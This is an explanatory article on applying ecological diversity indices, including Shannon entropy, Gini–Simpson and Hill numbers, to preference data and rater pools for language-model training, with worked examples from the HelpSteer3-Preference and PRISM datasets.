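# Measuring the diversity of preference data and rater pools with ecology's diversity indices

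## What preference data is and what a diversity index counts

Preference data record which of an AI model's responses people preferred, or how highly they scored each one. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these data to train and test their models. The people who supply the judgements, called raters, may number in the dozens or the thousands, and developers often describe a large pool of them as diverse. Ecologists have long measured the diversity of forests and reefs with a diversity index, a formula that computes a single number from the share of individuals belonging to each type. Anyone who applies such an index to raters has to decide what to count and which formula to use, and both decisions affect the result.

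### How comparisons become a reward score

A developer can check the answer to a mathematics problem automatically, but preferences matter where no right answer exists, as with two poems on the same subject. Lambert writes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that asking people to choose between responses is practical because they can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. In a typical task, a rater reads a prompt and two responses, then marks a preference on a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most developers reduce that grade to one chosen and one rejected response.

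They then train a second model, the reward model, to give every response a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which response people will choose. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores predict an even split. If ten raters compare A with B and seven choose A, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(7/3), about 0.85. The same gap fits ten wavering people who would each pick A seven times out of ten, so a single score per response cannot distinguish them from seven firm supporters of A and three firm opponents. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption behind this practice, which is that raters are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a shared truth.

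Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that scores fitted to pooled preferences rank three or more responses by Borda count, a voting rule based on the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the score. A response that most people find acceptable can therefore outrank one that some people love and others reject.

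Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers, perhaps 80%, come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all customers' pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but considerably hurts the students who need the money. Income affected the choices but was not an input to the reward model.

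Further training can widen a modest gap. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, the trained model's odds of producing A rather than B equal its earlier odds multiplied by exp(β(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the odds start even and β is set to an illustrative 5, a seven-to-three split among raters becomes odds of about 69 to 1.

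Real reward models may fail to capture even the size of the split. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found similar gaps in reward on items where raters agreed and items where they diverged, even when training used every rater's label instead of the majority vote. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 judgements per item and found that reward models tracked the average human rating less closely where raters disagreed most. Some of that drop may be arithmetic, since widely scattered ratings tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, which leaves less variation for any score to track.

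### Four tables from one dataset

An ecologist who surveys 100 trees might find 60 oaks, 30 beeches and 10 ashes. The trees are the individuals, the species are the types, and the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Every index in this section can be calculated from those shares alone. To apply an index to preference data, someone first has to decide what to count as the types.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, allows at least four choices. It is one of the few datasets that Lambert singles out for open data and documented methods. It contains 40,476 comparisons from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries or regions. Three to five people judged each comparison, and each wrote a sentence or two explaining why.

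The types can be the countries where the raters live, which Wang and colleagues list in a table. The United States supplies 57.3% of the pool for general tasks and 25.3% of the pool for coding, where India has 19.9% and Egypt 15.4%. Even a simple count of countries depends on how someone compiled the list. The table has 77 rows, but GB and UK are codes for the same country, as are GR and EL for Greece, so merging the duplicates leaves 75.

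The types can also be the raters, with each judgement counted as an individual. The resulting table shows how the work is spread among raters. A pool of thousands is less impressive if a few people did most of the judging. Three judgements on each of 40,476 comparisons come to about 19 per rater, but this average doesn't show what share of the judgements each rater made.

A third table counts the labels people gave a single item. It measures disagreement, and data cleaning can change the result. Wang and colleagues used a six-point scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three labels closest to one another and dropped the item if even those three spread over more than two points. If five raters answer −3, −2, +2, +2 and +3, the procedure keeps the last three, averages them and records +2. This removes both raters who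 preferred the first response, so an index computed afterwards would show near-agreement. The procedure is a sensible way to remove careless work, but it makes the data poorly suited to studying dissent.

The written justifications allow a fourth table, in which the types are the views people express. A person or a program must first decide which sentences make the same point. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) did this for text written by language models, grouping claims by meaning and then measuring how evenly the text was spread over the groups. The same steps would work on raters' justifications.

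These tables count different things, and a high diversity figure for one doesn't imply a high figure for the others. For example, raters from 75 countries can all choose response A, and ten neighbours can give ten different reasons for choosing it.

### Four indices and ten raters

An example pool of ten raters has five from the United States, two from the United Kingdom, and one each from India, Kenya and Brazil. Each country's share p of the pool is, in that order, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

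Richness, S, is the number of types present, here 5. One Kenyan adds as much to it as five Americans.

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain one would be about the type of a rater drawn at random:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The Americans contribute 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.347, the Britons 0.322 and each of the other three raters 0.230, for a total of 1.359. Entropy is zero when everyone belongs to one type and reaches its maximum, ln S, when all types are equally common.

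Evenness describes how equally the shares are spread over the types present. A common version divides the entropy by its maximum:

J = H / ln S

For this pool that is 1.359 / 1.609, or 0.845. A perfectly even pool scores 1.

The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two random draws give different types:

1 − Σ pᵢ²

The squares are 0.25, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. They sum to 0.32, so the index is 0.68. The formula allows the same person to be drawn twice, which matters in a pool this small. If the two people must be different, the probability is 0.756.

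Suppose the same ten people produce 100 judgements, with one rater supplying 55 and the others five each. On one item, seven prefer A and three prefer B. When asked why, four mention accuracy, three tone, two length and one a cultural reference.

| Types counted | Counts | Richness | Shannon entropy | Evenness | Gini–Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' countries | 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.359 | 0.845 | 0.680 |
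| The raters themselves | 55, then nine 5s | 10 | 1.677 | 0.728 | 0.675 |
| Labels on one item | 7, 3 | 2 | 0.611 | 0.881 | 0.420 |
| Reasons given | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 1.280 | 0.923 | 0.700 |

Excluding the labels, the raters are the most diverse list by both richness and entropy, followed by the countries and then the reasons. The Gini–Simpson index reverses this order, because one person's 55 judgements weigh heavily once the shares are squared. Ecologists have disputed how far a formula should discount rare types, and the Hill numbers, which address this question, came out of that dispute.

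With only two labels, entropy and the Gini–Simpson index always rank items in the same order, because both peak at an even split and fall steadily as the split becomes more lopsided. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured disagreement over yes-or-no labels with both indices and reached the same substantive findings either way. That agreement was expected with two labels, so it offers little reassurance that the indices will agree on tables with more rows, such as a table of countries.

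Adding people does not always make a pool more diverse, either. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, point out that more data generally raises richness or leaves it unchanged, but can worsen an existing imbalance. If ten more Americans joined the pool above, richness would stay at five, but the Gini–Simpson index would fall from 0.68 to 0.42.

Wang and colleagues report no diversity index for their raters' countries, but their percentages are enough to calculate one. The general-task pool has 22 countries, six of them with less than 0.05% of the raters each, and a Gini–Simpson index of about 0.63. The coding pool has 60 countries and an index of about 0.86. The coding pool is more diverse by both measures, but while it has nearly three times as many countries, the chance that two of its raters come from different countries is only a little more than a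 third higher.

### Variety, balance and disparity

These numbers would be the same if the raters from India, Kenya and Brazil had come from Ireland, Canada and Australia instead, although most people would call the original pool more diverse.

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, calls this missing element disparity. Stirling found that ideas of diversity in fields as far apart as ecology, finance and energy policy combine three properties. Variety is the number of types, balance is how much there is of each, and disparity is how different the types are from one another. Richness measures variety, evenness measures balance, and Shannon entropy and the Gini–Simpson index combine the two. None of these four indices measures disparity.

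Stirling argues for including disparity because twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Disparity alone is not enough either. An electricity system that takes 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may reasonably count as less diverse than one split equally among three more similar ones.

Disparity also matters before any counting begins, because someone has to judge which differences deserve separate categories. If coal, oil and gas count as three types, someone must still decide whether "renewable energy" is one type or six. Similarly, someone must decide whether "too long" and "wordy" are one complaint from raters or two. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* adds that the classification limits variety. On a six-point scale, an item can have at most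 six types of label, however many people rate it.

Stirling doubted that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely sound way, because each formula weights them in its own way. He proposed a formula whose weights the user can vary. Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) report in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* that later work found flaws in this formula. They keep the three properties but do not use the formula.

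Estève and colleagues surveyed how computational linguists measure diversity. They searched the field's main archive for papers from January 2019 to July 2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. They found 308, judged 269 relevant, and identified 188 that quantified diversity. These papers used over 100 different names for their measures. Some names referred to the same formula, and some single names covered several formulas.

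The most common type of measure was a plain count of categories, used in 77 papers. Another 52 used the average difference between pairs, which measures only disparity, and only three measured balance by itself. Authors rarely justified their choice of measure. The title search will have missed papers that treat diversity as a side issue, although a check of 100 further papers found little new.

Few papers in the survey measured the diversity of rater pools. Most measured the diversity of the text itself, such as the variety of words in a model's output or the languages and genres in a dataset. Only 24 measured diversity in how people or programs had processed the text, and those 24 cover collections of models and the internal parts of a single model as well as human raters.

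## How ecologists argued over diversity indices

Ecologists had too many diversity measures long before computational linguists did. By 1971, popular indices were ranking the same communities in opposite orders, and one critic proposed abandoning the term "species diversity". In 1973, Mark Hill showed that three of the most common measures are versions of a single formula and differ only in how much weight they give rare species. Estève and colleagues describe a growing consensus in ecology around that formula, although some ecologists still object to using it for every purpose.

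### Three early indices

DeJong (1975), in *A comparison of three diversity indices*, dates the search for a measure to 1922 and the first use of the term "species diversity" to a 1943 paper by Ronald Fisher, Steven Corbet and Carrington Williams. Those three were working with counts of butterflies and moths, and they faced a difficulty that also affects anyone who counts the countries in a rater pool: a larger sample usually contains more types. They found that the number of species S in a catch of N insects roughly followed a curve:

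S = α ln(1 + N/α)

If α is 10, a catch of 1,000 moths should contain about 46 species and a catch of 10,000 about 69. Because α is the same for both catches, it could serve as an index of diversity for catches of different sizes.

This works only if the counts follow the assumed curve, which has a few common species and a long tail of rare ones. In *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971), Hurlbert objected that real counts never fit such a curve exactly, so a difference between two values of α has no clear meaning. The curve would poorly describe, for example, a pool of 100 raters split evenly among four countries.

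*Measurement of Diversity* (Simpson, 1949) introduced a measure of concentration that doesn't require fitting a curve. The measure is Σ pᵢ², the sum that the Gini–Simpson index subtracts from 1. The index also works well with small samples. The version that excludes drawing the same individual twice gives an unbiased estimate for the whole population from a random sample, even when the number of species is unknown.

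Claude Shannon devised the third index, entropy, in the 1940s to measure the information in messages. With logarithms to base 2, it gives roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed, on average, to identify a randomly drawn symbol. Robert MacArthur used it in 1955 to measure the stability of food webs, and Ramon Margalef proposed further measures from information theory in 1958.

It suited MacArthur that entropy adds up across levels of classification. The entropy of a forest's species equals the entropy of its genera plus the average entropy of the species within each genus, weighted by the size of the genus. The same sum works for raters grouped by country and countries grouped by continent. Hurlbert thought this was a weak reason to adopt the index. He argued that ecologists had justified entropy by a loose analogy between letters on a page and animals in a community, and that nobody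 had explained what "bits per individual" meant for the animals.

### Hurlbert's "nonconcept"

Some ecologists used "species diversity" to mean the number of species in an area or sample (richness), while others meant a mixture of richness and evenness. Hurlbert concluded that the term conveyed only "something to do with community structure" and had become a "nonconcept".

Clearer definitions would not have satisfied Hurlbert. An index that combines richness with evenness must weight each of them, and the word "diversity" does not determine the weights. Reasonable indices can therefore disagree, as entropy and the Gini–Simpson index did in the earlier example about whether ten raters' countries or their shares of the work were more diverse. Hurlbert doubted that anyone would ever find an objective weighting, and he denied that communities have a natural order from least to most diverse.

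Hurlbert recommended choosing quantities to answer definite biological questions. One was the probability that two individuals who meet belong to different species, which is the Gini–Simpson index when individuals are drawn without replacement. He illustrated it with Alfred Russel Wallace's account of a traveller in the Amazon who notices a tree, looks for another of the same species, and walks from tree to tree without finding one. An insect that feeds on one species of tree has the same difficulty, so the probability describes something that affects its life.

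Hurlbert's other main proposal was the expected number of species in a random sample of n individuals. This number depends on n, which he considered informative. One community can yield more species in small samples while another yields more in large ones, so an animal that meets few others may experience the two communities differently from one that roams widely.

Hurlbert also defended the indices against the common complaint that they neglect rare species which may play a large part in an ecosystem. He compared the complaint to rejecting a tree's weight as a measurement because it takes little account of the leaves. An index based on abundance doesn't measure importance. The fungus that causes chestnut blight, for example, accounts for very little of the biological production in the forests of the eastern United States, yet it has a major influence on them. Likewise, a diversity index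 applied to raters can reflect how few of them objected to a chatbot's answer, but not whether the objectors were right.

### One formula for all three

Hill (1973), in *Diversity and Evenness*, proposed a continuum of measures instead of a single correct weighting. Each measure gives an effective number of species, and they differ only in how much weight they give to rare species. Hill built on a generalised form of entropy that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi had published in 1961.

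In *Entropy and diversity*, a book on the mathematics of diversity, Leinster (2020) explains the formula as an average of rarities. A type with share p has a rarity of 1/p, so a country that supplies a tenth of the raters has a rarity of 10. The diversity of a pool is the average rarity of its members. In the ten-rater pool, the five Americans each have a rarity of 2, the two Britons 5, and the raters from India, Kenya and Brazil 10.

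The indices differ in which kind of average they take of the ten rarities. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 5, which is the richness. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the rarities, is 3.89, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy. The harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals, is 3.13, which is the inverse Simpson index, 1/Σ pᵢ².

All three are power means. To calculate one, raise each rarity to the power 1 − q, take the ordinary average, and then undo the power:

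D_q = (Σ pᵢ × (1/pᵢ)^(1−q))^(1/(1−q)) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The result, D_q, is the Hill number of order q. At order 0, every type present contributes p⁰ = 1 to the sum, so the formula counts types. At order 2, it gives 1/Σ pᵢ². As q rises, the average moves towards the low rarities of the common types.

At order 1 the exponent 1/(1 − q) involves a division by zero, but the formula still approaches a definite value. Its logarithm is

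ln D_q = ln(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, the top and bottom of this fraction both approach zero. L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces each with its rate of change, gives Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ on top and −1 below. The limit is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, the Shannon entropy H, so D₁ = exp(H).

As q grows without limit, the largest share dominates the sum, and the formula approaches 1 divided by that share. Ecologists call this limit the Berger–Parker index. For the ten raters, it is 1/0.5, or 2.

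Hill numbers are called effective numbers because they equal the number of types when all types are equally common. With S such types, the sum is S × (1/S)^q, or S^(1−q), and the formula returns S at every order. A Hill number of 3.89 means that the pool is about as diverse, at that order, as one with slightly fewer than four equally common countries. MacArthur had already converted entropy in this way in 1965, and Hurlbert did the same with the Gini–Simpson index in the article where he attacked diversity as a concept.

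| Order | Familiar index | Value for the ten raters | Conversion | Effective number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Richness | 5 | none | 5 |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | 1.359 | exp(H) | 3.89 |
| 2 | Gini–Simpson index | 0.680 | 1 / (1 − index) | 3.13 |
| ∞ | Largest share | 0.500 | 1 / share | 2 |

The order 2 figure, 3.13, is also the average number of times someone would have to draw two raters at random, allowing the same rater to be drawn twice, to get a pair from the same country.

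Plotting the Hill number against q gives a diversity profile. The profile never rises as q increases, and it is flat only when all the types present are equally common. Leinster's example is the great apes, which have eight species, but 99.99% of the individuals are human. The profile starts at 8, the number of species, and drops almost immediately to just above 1, which shows the human dominance that a species count alone would miss.

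A profile also makes it harder to pick whichever index favours a preferred conclusion. It contains all the information in the list of shares except which share belongs to which type. Swapping the American and Kenyan shares of a rater pool would leave its profile unchanged, so a profile cannot show whether a pool matches a target composition, such as that of a country's population.

### Jost's case for effective numbers

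Ecologists kept reporting entropy and the Gini–Simpson index as "diversities" after Hill published his formula. Jost argued in *Entropy and diversity* (2006) that this had led them into serious errors. The radius of a sphere is an index of its volume, Jost wrote, but an engineer who used the radius in place of the volume in an equation would get dangerously wrong answers.

He began with a claim he expected biologists to accept, that a community of 16 equally common species is twice as diverse as a community of eight. Their base-2 entropies, 4 and 3, rank them correctly but do not show that one is twice as diverse as the other. This can mislead researchers in practice. If entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, falls from 4.5 to 4.1 after a habitat is treated, they may call the change small, even though the effective number of species has fallen from 90 to 60.

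The Gini–Simpson index is even harder to interpret because it cannot exceed 1. It equals 0.999999 for a million equally common types and 0.99 for a hundred, so losing 99.99% of the types lowers the index by about 1%. The same loss lowers the effective number of types at order 2 from a million to a hundred.

The same compression affects the earlier comparison of HelpSteer3-Preference's two rater pools. Their Gini–Simpson indices are about 0.63 for general tasks and 0.86 for coding, which convert to about 2.7 and 7 effective countries. At order 2, the coding pool is therefore more than two and a half times as diverse.

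Raw indices are most misleading when used in ratios. Ecologists had been dividing the average index for single sites by the index for the whole region to find out how much of the region's diversity an average site contains. Jost tested this on two imaginary bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and no species shared. Each site therefore has half of the 100 species. The Gini–Simpson index is 0.98 for each site and 0.99 for the two together, so the ratio is 0.99, which makes the communities look nearly identical. With effective numbers, the ratio is 50/100 at every order.

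Jost found the same distortion in a published study of butterflies in a South American rainforest. Most species lived mainly in the canopy or mainly in the understory, but the ratio of Gini–Simpson indices was 0.95. The ratio of effective numbers was 0.59, close to the minimum of 0.5 for two equally weighted communities with no overlap. A developer who used raw indices to check whether raters in two countries hold the same range of views could make the same mistake.

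Leinster adapts another of Jost's examples, in which an oil company plans to destroy the wildlife on half of a group of 16 islands. The islands are equal in size, share no species, and have an effective diversity of four species each, which makes 64 in all. The company's lawyers argue that entropy would fall from ln 64 to ln 32, so 83% of the diversity would survive. The environmentalists' lawyers reply that the islands to be destroyed have an entropy of ln 32 out of a total of ln 64, so 83% of the diversity would be lost. Both calculations are correct, but the proportion of diversity lost should be calculated from the effective number of species, which falls by half, from 64 to 32, and not from entropy.

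Hill numbers avoid these contradictions because of what Hill called the doubling property. Suppose someone divides each country's raters into two equal groups, those under 40 and those over 40, and counts every group as a separate type. Each share p becomes two shares of p/2, and the sum in the formula becomes

Σ 2 × (pᵢ/2)^q = 2^(1−q) × Σ pᵢ^q

Raising this to the power 1/(1 − q) gives exactly twice the original Hill number, for any order q and however uneven the shares. Combining two equally large pools that have the same list of shares but no countries in common also doubles the diversity.

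Doubling makes sense only if the types are meaningfully distinct. If an analyst split every category of rater complaint into two near-synonyms of equal size, such as "too long" and "wordy", the Hill number would also double, although the complaints themselves would be the same. Leinster and Christina Cobbold later addressed this problem with a measure that accounts for the similarity between types.

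### Which conditions single out the Hill numbers

Jost's examples show that Hill numbers behave sensibly, but they don't rule out another formula that does as well. Leinster lists six conditions that a measure based on shares alone should meet and proves that only Hill numbers meet all of them.

Four of the conditions are mild. The result must not depend on the order of the types, and adding a type with no members must not change it. A slight change in the shares of the types present must change the result only slightly. A pool with a single type must score 1.

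The fifth condition, replication, extends doubling to any number of copies. If several pools of equal size have the same list of shares but no types in common, their combined diversity must equal the diversity of one pool times the number of pools. Shannon entropy and the Gini–Simpson index fail this condition. They also equal 0 instead of 1 for a pool with only one type.

The sixth concerns pools of groups that share no types, such as raters classified by country and grouped by continent. Replacing one group with another of the same size and equal or greater diversity must not lower the pool's diversity. It follows that replacing a group with an equally diverse one of the same size must leave the pool's diversity unchanged.

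This last condition rules out some compromises, such as averaging richness and the inverse Simpson index to account for both rare and common types. That average meets the other five conditions. But suppose half of a pool is European, split equally among three countries, and the other half is Asian, all from one country. The European half scores 3 and the whole pool 3.5. Now replace the Europeans with a group from four countries, with about 68% from one of them and the rest split equally among the other three. The European half now has a richness of 4 and an inverse Simpson index of 2, so it still scores 3, but the whole pool scores 3.83. The total has changed even though each half's score is the same as before.

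The six conditions also allow Hill numbers of negative order, which can rate an uneven pool above an even one with the same types. Leinster excludes them by adding a condition that no mix of n types may score higher than n equally common types. This leaves the orders from zero to infinity.

The theorem does not determine which of those orders to use. It also assumes that diversity depends only on shares, and a critic who rejects the replication principle need not accept the conclusion.

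### Two pools whose profiles cross

The choice of order can determine which of two pools counts as more diverse. Suppose two pools each contain 100 raters. Pool A has 55 from one country and five from each of nine others, while pool B has 25 from each of four countries.

| Order q | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 7.59 | 4 |
| 1 | 5.35 | 4 |
| 1.44 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.08 | 4 |
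| ∞ | 1.82 | 4 |

Pool A is more diverse below about q = 1.44, where the profiles cross, because it has more countries, and Pool B is more diverse above that point because no country dominates it. The formula gives no reason to prefer either range of q.

The effect of q on rare types is clearer if the 45 raters in A's minority each come from a different country. Richness then rises from 10 to 46, and the order 1 figure roughly doubles, from 5.35 to 11.0, but the order 2 figure rises only from 3.08 to 3.26. However finely the minority were divided, the order 2 figure could never exceed 1/0.55², or 3.31, because 55 raters would still come from the largest country. A developer who reported only that figure would show almost no gain from recruiting in 36 more countries.

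Hurlbert's expected number of types helps relate these orders to a practical decision. Suppose a developer draws a panel at random from one of the two pools, without picking anyone twice. A panel of two contains an average of 1.68 countries if drawn from A and 1.76 if drawn from B. For a panel of ten, the averages are 4.75 for A and 3.81 for B. B gives more countries on average for panels of up to five people, and A does for all larger panels. Small panels mostly contain people from the common types, while larger ones start to include the rare types.

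The quantities that Hurlbert offered as alternatives to diversity are combinations of the diversities that Hill defined two years later. Leinster shows that when the same individual can be drawn more than once, the expected number of species in a sample of m can be calculated from the Hill numbers of orders 1 to m. For two draws, it is 2 − 1/D₂, which is the Gini–Simpson index plus 1.

Profiles often cross in real data. Leinster examined published figures for marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, where the profiles cross in at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. Two pools' profiles cannot cross if one pool's shares are more even than the other's in the strict sense called majorization, so the choice of order does not affect how those pools rank.

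These comparisons assume that the shares are known exactly. But a sample usually misses some rare types, which affects the low orders most, so comparing real pools also requires estimating what the samples missed.

### Objections to the Hill numbers

Jost called the converted figures "true diversities". Hoffmann and Hoffmann disputed in 2008 that there is a single true diversity, and Jost replied in 2009. The label is an overstatement, because Pool A has a "true diversity" of 10, 5.35 or 3.08, depending on the order, and nothing in the pool makes one of these figures truer than the others.

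Jost preferred order 1 because it weights each species exactly by its frequency, while lower orders favour rare species and higher orders favour common ones. That is a reasonable definition of neutrality, but someone with a reason to favour rare or common species need not follow it. For example, a team searching for overlooked harms has good reason to give rare views more weight than their share of the pool.

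Leinster answers the complaint about truth better, by arguing that no viewpoint on the importance of rare species is right or wrong. Scientists choose different orders for different purposes, and a profile shows the results for every order. A more modest version of Jost's claim is still useful. Once someone has chosen an order, the effective number is on a scale where "twice as diverse" has a clear meaning.

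Even then, which community counts as more diverse may depend on the baseline. In *Mathematical constraints on a family of biodiversity measures*, Gress and Rosenberg (2024) reanalysed the rainforest butterfly data that Jost had used. The understory had an effective number of 12.48 species at order 2, against 6.63 in the canopy, and was also more diverse at orders 0 and 1. Gress and Rosenberg then calculated the lowest and highest Hill numbers possible for each community, given its number of species and the share of its most common one. The canopy ranked higher within its range than the understory did within its own.

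This reversal does not show that the canopy was more diverse. The most common species made up 33% of the butterflies in the canopy and 17% in the understory, which is a large part of why the canopy's Hill numbers were lower. Adjusting for that share removes much of the difference in Hill numbers. The adjusted figure describes how varied a community is given the share of its most common species. A developer who could not reduce the share of American raters might want the equivalent figure for a rater pool, but it should have a different name from the unadjusted one.

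In *Hill numbers everywhere. Does it make ecological sense?*, Ricotta and Feoli (2024) question the doubling property. They accept that, for conservation, a community of 100 equally common species should count as twice as diverse as one of 50. But many ecological processes, including how communities respond to disturbance, are not linear. Adding one species to a community of five may change how it functions far more than adding one to a community of 500, yet the Hill number rises by 1 in both cases.

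The older indices do show diminishing returns. When there are S equally common species, adding another equally common species raises the Shannon entropy by roughly 1/S and the Gini–Simpson index by roughly 1/S². Going from five species to six raises the Gini–Simpson index by 0.033, and going from 500 to 501 raises it by about 0.000004. Communities of two, ten and 100 equally common species have Gini–Simpson indices of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99, and Hurlbert suggested in 1971 that the later additions might make little difference to an animal living there. Jost treats these diminishing returns as a defect of the index, while Ricotta and Feoli think they can realistically describe the process under study.

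The case against Hill numbers is a strong reason not to use them automatically, but a weaker reason not to use them at all. The Gini–Simpson index and the order 2 Hill number always rank pools the same way, because each increases with the other. The same is true of Shannon entropy and the order 1 Hill number. The disagreement is therefore about scale. If the benefit of extra types tapers off, a researcher can measure the effective number of types first and then study how the benefit depends on it. Choosing an index with a built-in rate of diminishing returns means assuming that rate in advance, and the true rate may be neither 1/S nor 1/S².

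Jost had allowed for raw indices in applications that call for their particular properties. If a developer sends each chatbot response to two randomly chosen raters and wants to know how often they will come from different countries, the Gini–Simpson index gives that probability, once adjusted so that the same person can't be chosen twice. Converting it to an effective number would only obscure the answer. The developer does need the conversion to say that one pool is twice as diverse as another, or that a change in recruitment has reduced the pool's diversity by a third.

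## PRISM: how diverse is a pool from 75 countries?

HelpSteer3-Preference gives its raters' countries only as percentages. PRISM, a preference dataset collected in late 2023, gives the number of people from each country, which is enough to calculate the pool's whole diversity profile. PRISM describes the pool as "1,500 diverse participants from 75 countries". Its effective number of types ranges from 74 to fewer than three, depending on the order of the diversity index and how finely one divides the world.

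### How the researchers built the pool

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues designed *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) so that researchers could trace preferences back to particular people. They recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. The team then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community or country.

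Up to four of the study's 21 models answered the opening message of each conversation. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The project collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses. The 1,500 participants include 104 who completed only the survey, so the published country counts include some people who never rated a response.

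Kirk and colleagues aimed for depth in the United States and the United Kingdom. Prolific supplied samples matched to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, but it matched each characteristic separately. A sample could have the right share of women and the right share of Black people but the wrong share of Black women. Two cyberattacks also interrupted some sessions, and some participants returned after Prolific had given their places to others. The US sample ended up with too many White and middle-aged people. Kirk and colleagues selected better-balanced subsets of 230 people in the US and 243 in the UK, which still differed from the census by up to about seven percentage points for some groups.

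In other countries, PRISM aimed for breadth, but Prolific's workforce made that difficult. Roughly 100,000 workers met the study's criteria, but 69% of them were in the US or the UK, and all those in Africa were in South Africa. PRISM set quotas to give world regions similar numbers of participants, with at most 100 places for any country outside the two census samples. Portugal had 3,284 eligible workers and supplied seven participants, while New Zealand had 389 and supplied 77.

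These quotas made the participants much more diverse by country, at order 2, than a random sample of Prolific workers would have been. The eligible workforce contained about 4.0 effective countries, and the participants came from 7.4 effective countries of residence.

### From 75 countries to fewer than ten

The appendix lists only 74 countries of birth. The total reaches 75 if "Prefer not to say", which three people answered, counts as a country. Similarly, participants lived in 37 named countries, not the stated 38. The table below leaves those answers out.

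| Types counted | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | 74 | 19.9 | 9.55 | 4.43 |
| Country of residence | 37 | 13.6 | 7.43 | 3.88 |
| Region of birth, with the US and UK separate | 10 | 7.25 | 6.26 | 4.43 |
| United Nations region of birth | 6 | 4.70 | 3.86 | 2.47 |
| Five equally common countries (imagined) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At order 1, PRISM is about as diverse as a pool split equally among 20 countries of birth, and at order 2, among fewer than ten. The main reason is that 338 participants were born in the US and 292 in the UK, together 42% of the pool. South Africa comes next with 91. The order 2 figure still implies about a 90% chance that two participants drawn at random were born in different countries.

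Most of the difference between 74 and 20 comes from countries with very few participants. Twenty-three countries, including Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia, have one participant each. If the researchers recruited again, they would probably miss some of these 23 countries and find others, but the order 2 figure would barely change.

Many of the countries are also in the pool by accident. The researchers tried to admit only people living in their country of birth, to avoid a sample biased towards expatriates. The survey later showed that 179 participants were living outside their country of birth, and the researchers kept them. Forty of the 74 birth countries have no residents in the pool. For example, 19 participants were born in Nigeria, but none live there. These 40 countries account for more than half of the richness but only 109 people, or 7% of the pool.

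Birth country is still informative, since someone born in Nigeria who lives in London may well bring a view that other Londoners lack. But people tried the models in only a minority of the 75 countries.

HelpSteer3-Preference lists where its raters live, so country of residence is the fairer basis for comparing it with PRISM. Its coding pool covers 60 countries and PRISM's pool covers 37, but both have roughly seven effective countries at order 2, and about a quarter of the people in each live in the US.

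Removing participants can make the pool more diverse. Without everyone born in the US or the UK, PRISM would have 867 participants from 72 countries, but the effective number of countries would rise from 19.9 to 32.7 at order 1 and from 9.55 to 21.4 at order 2. Kirk and colleagues note that researchers can drop or shrink the two census samples. This would spread participants more evenly across countries, but it would also discard the only parts of the pool designed to resemble a national population.

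### What merging countries does

The regional rows of the table group the same people into fewer, broader types. Kirk and colleagues use ten regions and keep the US, the UK and the Middle East separate. The UN's six broad regions put the UK in Europe and the US in Northern America. Europe then has 40% of the participants, and the order 2 figure falls to 3.86.

The effect of merging countries on the order 2 figure depends on how many participants they have. The appendix lists Hong Kong, with three people, separately from China, with four. Combining them lowers richness by one but leaves the order 2 figure at 9.55. Kirk and colleagues warn that populations with a shared history, such as those of Australia, the UK and Canada, are not independent. An extreme response to this warning would be to treat the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland as one type, which would contain 55%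 of the pool. Richness would fall only from 74 to 69, but the order 2 figure would fall from 9.55 to 3.17.

That merger is too crude for most purposes, since Irish and American participants may disagree about a lot. But it shows how much of PRISM's diversity at order 2 depends on treating those six countries as fully distinct.

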